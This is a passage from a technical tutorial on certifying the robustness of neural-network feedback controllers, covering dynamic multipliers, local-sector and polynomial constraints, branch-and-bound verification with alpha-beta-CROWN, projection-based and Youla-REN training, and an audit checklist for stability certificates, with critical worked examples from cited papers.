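for every non-negative weight h whose total is at most 1. Setting h = 0 recovers the sector, and the solver can choose h to suit the loop. Time-varying slopes can violate the inequality, so it removes the switching behaviour that defeated the test above.

For c = 20, the choice h(τ) = 99.9e^(−100τ) works on the nominal plant. The quantity that must have a positive real part becomes

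((jω + 0.1)/(jω + 100))·(1 + 20G(jω)),

and it does at every frequency.

Pauli and colleagues applied such multipliers to loops with neural networks in *Linear Systems with Neural Network Nonlinearities* (2021). They included acausal multipliers, in which h also covers negative delays. These multipliers make the problem larger because each filter adds its state to the loop. With one filter state per activation, the cart loop grows from 4 states to 20, and the search grows from 27 unknowns to at least 227.

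### When the plant error is LTI

The test gives each channel of Δ a constant multiplier, which covers every block of bounded L2 gain, including time-varying blocks that can absorb energy at one frequency and return it at another. An LTI block cannot move energy between frequencies, so its gain bound holds separately at each frequency. A designer who expects only LTI errors can therefore use a *dynamic multiplier*, a weight that varies with frequency.

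Suppose a loop has two uncertain channels. The signal w₁ affects only v₂, through 2/(s + 1), and w₂ affects only v₁, through 2s/(s + 1). The first path has its highest gain at low frequencies and the second at high frequencies. Constant multipliers have to cover both peaks at once, so they give a margin of 0.5. Multipliers that depend on frequency give 0.707, which is the exact margin for LTI blocks.

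Dynamic multipliers do not always improve the result. For the spinning satellite with errors at its two inputs, equal constant multipliers already give 0.0997, the same as the structured singular value. Dynamic multipliers also cannot help when there is a single input and a linear controller, because the margin for LTI errors then equals the margin for all errors.

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) recommends choosing the multiplier to match the error, with Zames–Falb multipliers for slope-restricted nonlinearities and rational dynamic ones for delays. But a certificate that uses dynamic multipliers for Δ covers a smaller class of errors. It no longer applies to an actuator whose gain drifts or saturates, so the designer must have grounds to rule those errors out.

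### Certifying a region

Some controllers cannot stabilize a plant from every starting state. For example, the output of ũ = −3tanh(x) never exceeds 3 in magnitude, so it cannot stabilize the unstable plant ẋ = x + u from far away. The global test correctly fails here, but the loop may still be safe for the states that occur in practice.

For |x| up to some limit r, the ratio tanh(x)/x stays between tanh(r)/r and 1. The designer runs the test with this *local sector*, which is narrower than [0, 1], and must also prove that |x| never exceeds r. The proof uses the function V. With V = x², V cannot exceed its starting value while |x| < r, so a state that starts inside this range cannot reach its edge.

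The result depends on the margin required:

| α (σ = 0) | Lowest constant gain covered | Certified starting points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | \|x\| < 2.98 |
| 0.353 | 0.70 | \|x\| < 2.03 |
| 0.667 | 0.50 | \|x\| < 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | \|x\| < 0.65 |

These regions cannot be larger, because a plant with the lowest gain diverges from starting points outside them. The region shrinks to nothing as α approaches the linearised margin of 1. A margin for such a loop is therefore meaningful only when given with the region in which it holds.

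In a larger network, each activation has its own input range, and the certified region is a set V ≤ ρ on which every input stays within its range. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2022) developed this approach for neural networks in *Stability Analysis Using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. The Berkeley dissertation *Robustness in Nonlinear and Learning Based Control* uses the same kind of set to measure robustness to perturbations described by integral quadratic constraints. With local sectors, memoryless feedforward networks can also pass on unstable plants, where the global test always rejects them.

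### Polynomial constraints and a polynomial V

Even a local sector describes tanh poorly, because tanh is nearly a straight line at small inputs and nearly flat at large ones. Junnarkar, Seiler and Arcak (2026), in *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, replace the quadratic inequality with one of higher degree. For w = tanh(v), one of their examples is

(v − w³ − w)(w³/6 + w − v) ≥ 0.

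At v = 1, where the true value of w is 0.76, the inequality confines w to between 0.68 and 0.88, whereas the sector allows anything from 0 to 1. The inequality holds only for |v| up to about 1.79, so using it also requires a proof that the state stays in a region where |v| is within that limit.

The method searches for V among polynomials, not only quadratic forms. It uses *sum-of-squares programming*, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The search is a semidefinite program, but its size grows combinatorially with the number of states and the polynomial degree.

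Junnarkar and colleagues also show how to find what limits the result. If the region stops growing, the designer first raises the degrees of the polynomials. If that does not help, the designer evaluates the constraint along the region's boundary, using the true activation. A value near zero there means the constraint is limiting the result and needs to be tighter or hold over a wider range.

### Checking the network by branch and bound

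The methods so far replace each activation with a set of inequalities. The verifier α,β-CROWN works with the activation itself. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, it tries to prove that a function F is positive everywhere in a box:

1. Write F as a chain of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and activations.
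2. Over the box, enclose each nonlinear operation between two linear functions.
3. Combine these into one linear function that lies below F throughout the box, and calculate its smallest value, which occurs at a corner.
4. If that value is positive, the box is proved. Otherwise, split the box and repeat the calculation on each part.

For x between 0 and 1, the function F(x) = 0.6 − x + ReLU(2x − 1) has a minimum of 0.1, at x = 0.5. Replacing the ReLU with its lower bound of 0 gives 0.6 − x, which falls to −0.4, so the first attempt is inconclusive. Splitting the interval at 0.5 makes the ReLU exactly 0 on the left half and exactly 2x − 1 on the right, and the minimum on each half is 0.1.

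Each split tightens the linear bounds, so the approximation error shrinks with the boxes, whereas a sector has the same width at every scale. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes needed can grow quickly with the number of states.

In their 2026 work on adversarial training, Junnarkar and colleagues use this verifier on controllers for uncertain plants. They convert the loop to discrete time and prove that, from every state with V ≤ ρ, the next state also satisfies V ≤ ρ and V rises by no more than an allowance that depends on the disturbance and the controlled output. For a pure stability proof, the allowance is zero.

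The verifier works on a finite box, but in the stability experiment the bound on the uncertain signal w depends on the command v, with |w| at most α|v|. The program therefore substitutes αw̃v for w and lets w̃ range from −1 to 1. The box then covers every permitted w and no others.

A box containing the origin can also never pass, because the verifier proves only strict inequalities and the change in V is exactly zero at the origin. The program therefore excludes a ball of radius about 0.03 around the origin, where the squares of the state, w and the disturbance sum to less than about 0.001. The tutorial's simplified example instead allows a small tolerance in the inequality. In either case, convergence to the origin itself needs a separate proof. A matrix inequality with a very narrow local sector is a natural candidate.

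### Training on counterexamples

The same program can adjust V, or V and the controller together, so that the verifier succeeds on a larger region. It starts with a controller and a quadratic V obtained from matrix inequalities, then multiplies the quadratic form by a factor that a small neural network computes. The factor is always positive, so V remains positive away from the origin.

The program then trains in cycles, sampling random points in the current box and penalising violations of the two conditions. Random samples can miss violations in very thin regions, so the program also runs a gradient search for the worst points and stores them for later training steps. To push the region to grow, it also penalises chosen states near the edge of the initial region that fall outside the current one. When the gradient search finds no violations for several rounds, the program runs simulations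 from a larger box to find where the controller still works, and expands the current box accordingly.

None of these steps proves anything. After training, the program fixes all parameters and runs α,β-CROWN at different values of ρ to find the largest certified region.

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum whose motor can deliver only about 2% more torque than is needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller was a RINN with two states and eight activations. The first experiment required an L2 gain of at most 100 from a disturbance torque to the pendulum's state, with the disturbance limited to 10% of the motor's maximum. The second required stability for every input error w with |w| ≤ 0.25|v|. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and the total computing time.

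| Method | Area, L2 gain | Time | Area, uncertain plant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Trained V, same controller | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The final area is 78 times the matrix-inequality result in the first experiment and 10 times in the second. Most of the increase comes from changing the verifier. In the first experiment, α,β-CROWN certifies 51 times the matrix-inequality area with the same controller and the same V, so the original controller was much safer than its first certificate indicated. Training then increases the certified area by about another half.

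The factor of 78 depends heavily on a small baseline. The matrix inequalities used local sectors for both the sine term and the motor's limit, with a search over their ranges. But the search kept V fixed from the initial design, which had ignored the motor's limit. A V chosen to maximise the region might have narrowed the gap. Both experiments also use the same small pendulum, so they do not show how the ratio changes for larger systems.

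The gradient search also gives an upper estimate of the area that can be certified with a given V. For the trained controller in the first experiment, it found no violation up to an area of 13.1, compared with the certified 12.5, so better verification could add little for that V.

Training can also optimise the verifier's certified bounds directly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, splitting difficult boxes during training. On a planar quadrotor, they report a stability region 164 times larger than that of a method trained on counterexamples, with verification more than 11 times faster. Their method guarantees Lyapunov stability within a region, but not a disk margin.

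### Errors with memory

The adversarial-training method requires |w(t)| ≤ α|v(t)| at every instant. When v is the command, this bound corresponds to σ = −1, and α = 0.25 covers every gain between 0.75 and 1.25, including gains that vary over time. The bound does not cover all of M_α.

For example, the lag α/(τs + 1) has an L2 gain of α. If its input v is a short pulse, its output w is still nonzero after v has returned to zero, which violates the bound at that instant. Delays and unmodelled vibrations violate it in the same way. Such errors can belong to M_α, but the certificate does not cover them. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) also uses branch and bound. It considers additive disturbances whose size is bounded by a function of the current state, so its bound also applies at each instant.

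Junnarkar and colleagues leave integral constraints to future work. The abstract of the Berkeley dissertation *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers* describes a branch-and-bound method that uses integral quadratic constraints to describe the uncertainties but does not need to approximate the known nonlinearities this way. The method would close the gap if it includes constraints that hold only when summed over time. The abstract does not specify whether it does, and the term "integral quadratic constraints" also covers constraints that hold at each instant.

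The region theorem in the work on polynomial constraints suggests how such a proof could run. In discrete time, the condition would be

V(next state) − V(state) + λ(α²v² − w²) ≤ 0

for all states in the region and all w. Summing over time then keeps V at or below its starting value, as in the proof for the matrix inequality, so the state stays in the region. The multiplier λ must be constant here, whereas a constraint that holds at each instant allows it to vary with the state. A verifier would also need a bound on w, since a block with memory can release stored energy when v is small.

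### Comparing the loop with a trusted model

The Keep-Close method of Zenati and Aouf instead bounds how far the neural-network loop can deviate from a linear reference loop that the designer already trusts. It leaves the trained controller unchanged.

Both loops start from the same known state and receive the same reference signal d. Let x̂ be the state of the reference loop and z the difference between the two outputs. The analysis splits the difference between the two controllers' commands into two parts:

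- The network receives x instead of x̂. By the mean value theorem, the resulting change in its command equals its slope at some intermediate point times x − x̂. The unknown slope becomes a time-varying parameter with a known range.
- The network does not copy the reference controller exactly, even at x̂. The method linearises this training error at zero and bounds the remainder with a quadratic constraint.

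The remaining system is linear, with a varying parameter and constrained blocks, and matrix inequalities can handle it. The first theorem bounds ‖z‖, the L2 norm of z (the square root of its energy), by γ√(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²). The second bounds the largest instantaneous value of z by σ times the same quantity, √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²), where σ is unrelated to the skew. Both theorems require d and x̂ to have finite energy and the network to be differentiable, which excludes ReLU.

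The first case study is a robot arm whose controller has 13 tanh neurons. Zenati and Aouf report γ = 0.040 and draw a band around the reference angle in which the arm should remain. They derive the band by treating the L2 bound as a limit on the deviation at each instant, which is not valid. A deviation of 1 radian that lasts a millisecond has an L2 norm of only 0.03, so a guaranteed band needs the second theorem.

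The printed numbers for the arm are also inconsistent with a finite γ. With these numbers, the controller's command rises by 11.21 per radian of angle near rest, while gravity's restoring term is only 10. The linearised loop would then have the characteristic equation s² + 2s − 1.21 = 0, with an unstable pole at about 0.49. The article may contain a sign error, but the reported bound does not follow from the data as printed.

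The second case study is a lander controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons each. The values of γ are 0.099, 0.199 and 0.158 for the three position coordinates, and between 0.012 and 0.024 for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings that started more than 8 km away in the x-direction, the final error in that direction stayed between −170 and 70 metres.

Keep-Close is useful when a good linear controller exists and the network should behave like it. But the bound γ measures performance and does not give a disk margin. To cover M_α, the designer would have to include the disk-margin block among the constrained blocks. A network that outperforms the reference by behaving differently would also get a large γ, even if it were stable.

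## Training a controller that passes

A controller whose true margin is below the requirement has to change. More training on the same reward may not help, because the reward does not measure the margin.

### Margins of controllers trained on reward

An engineer can obtain a margin indirectly by making the reward penalise large commands more heavily. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much speed this costs. Their plant is a motor turning a load,

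G(s) = 1/(s(1 + s)(1 + τs)),

and the learning methods see the load's angle and speed but not the extra state that comes with the short time constant τ. The loop has to keep |S| below 1.7 and |T| below 1.3, which correspond to disk margins of 0.59 at σ = +1 and 0.77 at σ = −1. They lowered the penalty on commands until the loop reached one of these limits, and recorded the time the output took to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value.

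| Neglected τ | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

The model-free method learns the long-run cost of each action directly from data. The model-based method fits a second-order model to the data and computes the best controller for it. A neglected time constant of 0.01, a hundredth of the plant's main one, makes the model-free loop 13 times slower at the same margin, but the model-based loop only 1.4 times slower. Low-pass filters on the states and commands make the model-free method less sensitive to the neglected time constant. Both controllers are linear and there is only one plant, so the table does not give typical figures for neural networks.

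More data does not remove the problem if the best controller is itself fragile. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, study linear plants with noisy, partial measurements and a quadratic cost, the setting of Doyle's example. They prove a lower bound on the extra cost that any learner pays compared with the optimal controller, provided the learner outputs a stabilising linear controller. With one unknown parameter and N recorded trajectories, where N is large enough, the worst extra cost over plants close to the given one is at least

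H/(4·I·N).

H measures how quickly the cost rises when the designer's parameter value is slightly wrong, and I measures how much information one trajectory provides about that parameter.

In the paper's version of Doyle's example, the unknown parameter is the plant's input gain, and a number r sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on commands. As r shrinks, H grows like 2048/r^1.5, while I tends to a constant under a fixed stabilising controller. Dividing r by 100 therefore multiplies the required data by 1000. The margin also shrinks with r. Calculating the closed-loop poles from the paper's matrices shows that a gain increase of roughly r/8 destabilises the optimal loop, which is about 0.1% for r = 0.01. A learner with unlimited data would converge to the optimal controller and so have this same small margin.

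Neural networks can fail in the same way. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, trained recurrent networks to balance a 10-metre pole on a cart when the pole's mass could be anything from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. One type of policy added a network's output to that of a stabilising linear controller. Although training used random masses from the whole range, the policy they examined became unstable at small masses. Its motion looked almost the same as a stable controller's within the training period and diverged only afterwards, so the reward did not reveal the fault.

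### Alternating between reward and margin

Junnarkar and colleagues instead make the margin a hard constraint. After a reinforcement learning step changes the controller's parameters from θ to θ′, the program checks θ′ against the matrix inequality of Lemma 3.1. If θ′ fails, the program replaces it with nearby parameters that pass, a step called *projection*.

For example, take the plant ẋ = x + u, the controller ũ = −ax, and the requirement α = 0.353 at σ = 0. The actuator's gain may fall to 0.70, so the controller passes if a exceeds 1/0.70 = 1.43. If a reward step lowers a to 1.2, the projection raises it to just above 1.43.

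Finding the nearest passing controller is hard when there are many parameters, because the set of passing controllers is not convex. Reversing the sign of a controller's memory state x_k changes the sign of every matrix that writes to the memory or reads from it, but the controller still sends the same commands. The two versions therefore either both pass or both fail. The controller halfway between them has zeros in all these matrices, so its memory has no effect. On the rigid cart, where the controller measures only position, this halfway controller cannot damp the motion, so it fails.

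When both the controller and the certificate are unknown, the inequality contains products of unknowns, such as X times the controller's matrices. Fixing X, Λp and Λk makes the search for θ convex but excludes good controllers. In the example above, with X = 1 and Λp = 0.8, only values of a between about 1.68 and 19 pass the test. The projection would then move a from 1.2 to 1.68, twice as far as necessary.

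### The change of variables in Lemma 4.1

Lemma 4.1 removes most of these products by treating each one as a single new unknown. It adapts a method from linear robust control. For simplicity, Junnarkar and colleagues give the controller as many states as the plant. They divide X and its inverse into blocks,

X = [S, U; Uᵀ, ∗] and X⁻¹ = [R, V; Vᵀ, ∗],

where the asterisks mark blocks that the method does not need by name. The new unknowns include

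N_B = S B_p D_kuw + U B_kw

N_C = Λk D_kvy C_p R + Λk C_kv Vᵀ

D̂_kvy = Λk D_kvy and D̂_kvw = Λk D_kvw.

Another matrix, N_A, combines A_k, B_ky, C_ku and D_kuy in the same way. S, R, Λk and D_kuw remain separate unknowns. Together, these quantities form θ̂.

Two operations make the inequality linear in θ̂. The first removes the squared terms by enlarging the matrix. For real numbers a and b, b² ≤ a holds exactly when the matrix [−a, b; b, −1] has no positive eigenvalue, and b enters the matrix linearly. The second multiplies the inequality on both sides by a matrix built from R and V, which turns the products of X and the controller's matrices into the new unknowns.

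The change of variables also solves the problem with the reversed memory. Reversing x_k changes the sign of both U and B_kw, so their product stays the same, and the two versions of the controller have the same θ̂.

After solving for θ̂, the program recovers the controller by choosing U and V so that VUᵀ = I − RS, then solving linear equations for the controller's matrices. The condition that [R, I; I, S] has only positive eigenvalues guarantees that I − RS is invertible, so the equations have a solution. In their work on dissipativity, Junnarkar and colleagues prove that, for a given Λp, a controller with a certificate in which X and Λk are positive definite exists if and only if a suitable θ̂ exists, so the change of variables rules out no such controller.

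### Why Λp stays fixed

The controller matrices C_kv, D_kvw and D_kvy determine only the inputs to the activations, and the inequality always multiplies them by the multiplier Λk. The program can therefore solve for the products and divide by Λk afterwards. This substitution doesn't work for the multiplier Λp, because the command ũ both drives the plant and enters the plant-error block. The controller matrix D_kuw thus appears once with Λp and once without it, and no single new unknown can replace both terms. Junnarkar and colleagues keep Λp fixed during the projection for this reason.

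With one plant input, fixing Λp does not exclude any controllers. Λp is then a single positive number, and because a certificate can be scaled freely, any positive value works. In the example, fixing Λp = 0.8 and letting X vary recovers the full range a > 1.43. With several inputs, the ratios between the entries of Λp matter, and fixing them at poorly chosen values can exclude controllers that would otherwise pass.

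### Why the program projects twice

The first projection finds the θ̂ closest to the one computed from θ′. This distance also includes changes in S, R and Λk, which belong to the certificate. The size of a change in θ̂ can be a poor measure of how much the controller changes.

The program therefore keeps only X and Λk from the first projection. With these and Λp fixed, it finds the controller θ closest to θ′ in the original parameters. This problem is convex, and it has a solution because the controller recovered from θ̂ passes with this certificate. This second projection usually undoes less of the training than using the recovered controller directly.

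The result may still not be the nearest passing controller. U and V also set the coordinates of the controller's memory, and many choices of U and V satisfy VUᵀ = I − RS. Junnarkar and colleagues suggest using a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, but this does not account for the coordinates that θ′ uses. If the two sets of coordinates differ, the controller can move further than necessary.

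If I − RS is almost singular, X becomes badly scaled, which causes numerical trouble. To avoid this, Junnarkar and colleagues solve the first projection twice in their work on dissipativity. The first solve finds the smallest possible distance, δ. The second keeps [R, I; I, S] as far from singular as possible while allowing a slightly larger distance, such as 1.1δ.

### Algorithm 1 from start to finish

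The training program repeats these steps.

1. Start from a controller θ and matrices X, Λp and Λk.
2. Let reinforcement learning change θ to θ′.
3. Search for a certificate for θ′. If there is one, keep θ′ and the new certificate and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, use the most recent X and Λk to convert θ′ to θ̂′.
5. Project θ̂′ onto the set that Lemma 4.1 allows, with Λp at its last value, and extract X and Λk.
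6. Find the controller closest to θ′ that passes with these matrices, and return to step 2.

Step 3 avoids the more expensive projection when the controller already passes. It is also the only step that updates Λp.

The algorithm can start from an arbitrary θ, with identity matrices for X, Λp and Λk, but those matrices don't certify the controller, and the first projection may change it a lot. Junnarkar and colleagues suggest starting from a linear controller that stabilises the plant, preferably for the whole class. A RINN can reproduce such a controller exactly if its activations don't affect the command or the memory. The activations should still receive a signal, because otherwise the gradient would be zero and the controller could not learn to use them.

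Every iteration ends with a certified controller, so the designer can stop after any of them. But the reward is not guaranteed to rise from one iteration to the next. The learning step ignores the constraint and can repeatedly push the controller out of the passing set, and each projection back into the set can reduce the reward.

For the cart controller, the projection in step 5 has 383 unknowns, compared with 27 for the test in step 3. D̂_kvw, the matrix of connections between activations, accounts for 256 of the 383. Doubling the number of activations roughly quadruples the number of entries in that matrix.

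### The flexible-rod experiment

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on their flexible rod on a cart. They required a disk margin of α = 0.353 at σ = 0 on the two-state rigid model, but trained and evaluated the controllers on the four-state flexible model, which lies outside the certified class.

Each run lasted 2 seconds, with a command every millisecond. The cart started within 1 metre of the centre with the rod bent by up to 0.44 metres, and both could already be moving. At each step the reward was

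exp(−‖x‖²) + exp(−u²),

where x contains the positions and velocities of the cart and the rod. Each term is at most 1, so 2000 steps can earn at most 4000 points.

The comparison covered four controllers, all trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The two RINNs each had two states and 16 tanh units. The fully connected network had two layers of 19 tanh units, chosen to match the RINNs' number of parameters. The rewards are approximate means over three training runs.

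| Controller | Certified margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | none | 3000 |
| RINN without constraint | none | 3000 |
| RINN with projection | 0.353 | 2250 |
| Linear controller with projection | 0.353 | 1500 |

The certified RINN needed half the learning rate of the others because its training was unstable. Junnarkar and colleagues interpret the ranking as a typical trade-off between performance and robustness, and note the 750-point gain over the linear controller at the same margin.

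The reward makes both comparisons hard to interpret. A controller that never pushes the cart earns the full point for its command at every step. That gives it 2000 points, more than the linear controller's 1500, before counting the points it earns for the state. With the stated masses and a steel rod, its total is, by a rough calculation, between 2500 and 3000, higher than that of either certified controller. It fails the margin requirement only because the cart may roll away.

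A very gentle controller can pass and still score almost as well. For a cart with a total mass of 1.2 kg, consider ũ = −K(s)y with

K(s) = 1.2ω₀²(3s + ω₀)/(s + 3ω₀).

This places all three closed-loop poles of the rigid model at −ω₀, and the disk margin at σ = 0 is exactly 1 for every positive ω₀. With ω₀ = 0.1, the command stays below about 0.2 newtons from every training start, so the command term alone adds over 1900 points to the score. As ω₀ shrinks, the score approaches the score with no control, but the margin stays at 1.

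So a linear controller with this margin can score far above 1500, and the extra 750 points are not evidence that the task needs a nonlinear controller. The gap between 2250 and 3000 is also larger than the loss that the margin makes unavoidable, since passing controllers can score above 2250 and perhaps close to 3000. The differences probably come largely from how well each training run found good parameters. A reward that gives more weight to bringing the cart to rest would be a better test.

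Three runs per controller also limit the statistical evidence. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three runs of the second with probability 1/20. The runs do show that training with the projection from start to finish can produce a certified controller with 16 activations. But Junnarkar and colleagues compare only rewards and do not report how any controller behaves when the plant's gain or phase changes, so the experiment does not show whether the margin prevented any failures.

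### Controllers that are stable by construction

The second route chooses a family of controllers in which every member stabilises the nominal plant, so training needs no test or projection. The Youla-REN of Barbara and colleagues builds on the Youla parameterization, a classical description of all linear controllers that stabilise a linear plant. It has three parts:

- a *base controller* that already stabilises the plant
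- an *observer*, which runs a model of the plant and predicts the next measurement
- a stable neural network that receives only the prediction error and adds its output to the base controller's command.

For a linear plant, take the state equation x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where x⁺ is the state at the next time step and w is a disturbance. The measurement is y = Cx + n, where n is noise. The observer computes

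x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂),

where L here is a matrix of gains. Subtracting the two equations gives the observer's error x̃ = x − x̂:

x̃⁺ = (A − LC)x̃ + w − Ln.

The command u cancels because the plant and the observer both receive it, so the network's input, y − Cx̂, depends on disturbances and noise but not on the network's own output. There is no feedback loop around the network, so a stable network cannot destabilise the plant, however strongly it responds to its input.

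The network is a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), which has nearly the same structure as a RINN but runs in discrete time. A smooth formula converts any list of real numbers into the weights of a REN that is contracting and Lipschitz, so an ordinary gradient method can adjust the list without constraints. *Contracting* means that two copies of the network with different initial states but the same input converge exponentially. *Lipschitz* means that the energy of a change in the output is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the change in the input, apart from the effect of the initial states.

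For linear plants, Barbara and colleagues prove that every contracting and Lipschitz network gives a contracting and Lipschitz closed loop, and that every controller that achieves such a loop has this form. The same holds for nonlinear plants if the controller measures the whole state. With partial measurements of a nonlinear plant, u no longer cancels exactly, so two trajectories under the same disturbance may not converge, but the distance between them stays within a bound proportional to the size of the disturbance.

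They also trained a Youla-REN on Doyle's example. Over ten random starts, it converged smoothly to a cost near the optimum. A network of the same type that received the measurements directly, rather than the prediction errors, produced unstable controllers during training. Some of these looked stable for the 100 seconds used in training but diverged later.

### Whether this gives a disk margin

The guarantee so far covers only the nominal plant. For a linear plant, the Youla-REN family includes every stabilising linear controller, even very fragile ones such as the optimal controller in Doyle's example.

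A one-state example shows how the guarantee fails. The plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + fu with y = x, where f is the actuator's gain and the model assumes f = 1. The base controller sends −0.7x̂, and the observer gain is 0.9. The error then follows

x̃⁺ = 0.3x̃ + (f − 1)u.

At f = 1 the command cancels out of the prediction error, which is the network's input, so any stable network keeps the loop stable. At other values of f, the network's output affects its own input. For example, if the network multiplies the prediction error by 4, the nominal loop is stable, with poles at 0.5 and 0.3. At f = 1.2, the product of the poles is 1.24, so at least one lies outside the unit circle and the loop is unstable.

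Limiting the network's gain restores a stability guarantee. For every stable LTI error with |f − 1| up to 0.2 at each frequency, the gain from the network's output back to its input is at most about 0.37. By the small gain theorem, all these loops are stable if the network's L2 gain is below 2.7, which gives a disk margin of 0.2 at σ = −1 for LTI errors. The base controller alone has a margin of 0.56 at the same skew, so the designer gives up part of that margin to let the network react more strongly.

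Barbara and colleagues use the same principle for the cart with an uncertain pole mass, but they do not state a disk margin. They bound the gain from the network's output to the prediction error across the range of masses and limit the network accordingly. A frequency weight lets the network react more strongly at frequencies where this gain is small. The resulting controller stayed stable across the range and performed nearly as well as a time-invariant linear controller designed for the known mass. Removing the weight, replacing the network with a linear system, and feeding the network the measurements directly each worsened performance, the last by far the most.

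This guarantee covers errors in one physical parameter, but it does not automatically cover an actuator that lags or weakens. To claim a disk margin, the designer would have to calculate the gain bound with the disk's uncertainty block at the plant input, as in the one-state example. If the plant, base controller and observer are all linear, the designer could instead train the controller first and test it afterwards, though it may fail the test. The complete controller is then a linear system connected to activations, so a discrete-time version of Lemma 3.1 applies once the designer has dealt with the REN's biases.

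### Choosing between the two routes

The projection method does not need a stabilising controller in advance, although starting from one helps. The Youla-REN needs both a base controller and an observer, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the observer's model is. The controller and observer are standard designs for a linear plant, but finding a suitable observer may be the hardest part for a nonlinear plant with partial measurements.

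Once these parts exist, training the Youla-REN takes much less computation than projection. Each update is an ordinary gradient step, though the controller has to solve an equation for its activations at every time step, which can be slow for large networks. Projection requires solving at least one semidefinite program after every learning step, and several when the test fails. It is practical for networks with tens of activations, but solver time grows so steeply that it is a poor choice for hundreds.

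The choice of method also depends on the plant. Projection uses a linear design model and describes nonlinearities and uncertain parameters with quadratic constraints, so if the plant is strongly nonlinear, there may be no controller that passes. The Youla-REN can use the nonlinear model directly. If the plant has only a few states and the loop needs to be safe only within a limited region, training on counterexamples is an alternative to both.

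If the specification requires a disk margin against time-varying and nonlinear errors, projection is the more direct choice, because every controller it returns is certified to have that margin. The Youla-REN suits a designer who trusts the model and wants a large network to improve on an existing controller. That designer should either limit the network's gain for the required disk or test the finished controller before relying on it for a margin.

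## Auditing a certificate before relying on it

A reviewer who did not train the controller can still check the claim made for it, but the developer has to provide the controller's matrices, the nominal plant, α and σ, and the certificate X, Λp and Λk. Checking a certificate takes much less computation than searching for one. Even for a network with two layers of 256 activations, factorising the finished matrix once takes well under a second.

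The table lists the checks in order. The cheap ones come first, because a fault there makes the later ones pointless.

| Check | Fault it catches | How the fault shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the matrix | Wrong sign or block | Matrix and loop equations disagree at random values | Correct the matrix and search again |
| Recompute the eigenvalues | Solver accepted a near miss | Largest eigenvalue is positive, zero or barely negative | Lower α or demand more slack |
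| Repeat in exact or interval arithmetic | Rounding error in the recheck | A sign is wrong or stays undecided | Raise the precision or the slack |
| Run the deployed code | Biases, input scaling, rounded weights | Commands differ from the certified controller's | Retest the deployed version |
| Add up the delays | Sampling and computing time missing from the model | The lag uses much of the phase allowance | Put the delay in the nominal plant |
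| Divide the real plant by the nominal one | Real plant outside the class | \|δ\| reaches α at some frequency | Improve the model or add a weight |
| Compare the claim with the theorem | Claim too broad | Sensor errors, other operating points or state limits appear only in the claim | Narrow the claim or prove more |
| Measure the margin | Effects that every model omits | The loop tolerates less than expected | Find the cause and model it |

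### Rebuilding the matrix

The reviewer assembles the matrix of Lemma 3.1 without using the developer's code. A wrong sign in one block can let an unstable loop pass, and higher numerical precision will not reveal the error.

Random numbers will. The reviewer picks values for x, w_p and w_k, calculates

V̇ + α²v_pᵀΛp v_p − w_pᵀΛp w_p + 2w_kᵀΛk(v_k − w_k)

directly from the loop's equations, and compares the result with the matrix's quadratic form. Take the earlier example with plant ẋ = x + u, controller ũ = −2x − tanh(x) and α = 0.6. For x = w_p = 1 and w_k = 0, the loop equations give ẋ = 0 and v_p = −1.5, so the expression equals 0.288 × 2.25 − 0.8 = −0.152. The matrix gives −0.848 − 0.728 + 2 × 0.712 = −0.152, so the two agree.

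The reviewer then checks that the eigenvalues of X are positive, that no entry of Λp or Λk is negative, and that the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix is negative. Double precision works well here because the matrix is symmetric, so by Weyl's theorem an error matrix E moves each eigenvalue by at most the norm of E. Rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶ times the size of the entries, so a largest eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ is safely negative for a small matrix with entries up to about 1000.

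Closed-loop poles are a less reliable check because they are the eigenvalues of a matrix that is not symmetric. *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control* (Katsamaki and Rouillier, 2026) gives the example of the polynomial (s² + 2⁻¹⁰s + 1)⁵, whose roots all have real part −0.0005. In double precision, the standard method finds a root with real part +0.00007, wrongly indicating instability. This happens because each root is repeated five times, which turns a relative error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the coefficients into a shift of about 0.0006 in the roots.

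### When a solver wrongly reports success

Solvers accept small violations of the constraints, and a small violation can hide a completely false claim. Consider a cart that nothing pushes or brakes, with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = 0. After one push it rolls forever, so no certificate can exist. But take

X = [10⁻⁶, −5·10⁻⁴; −5·10⁻⁴, 1].

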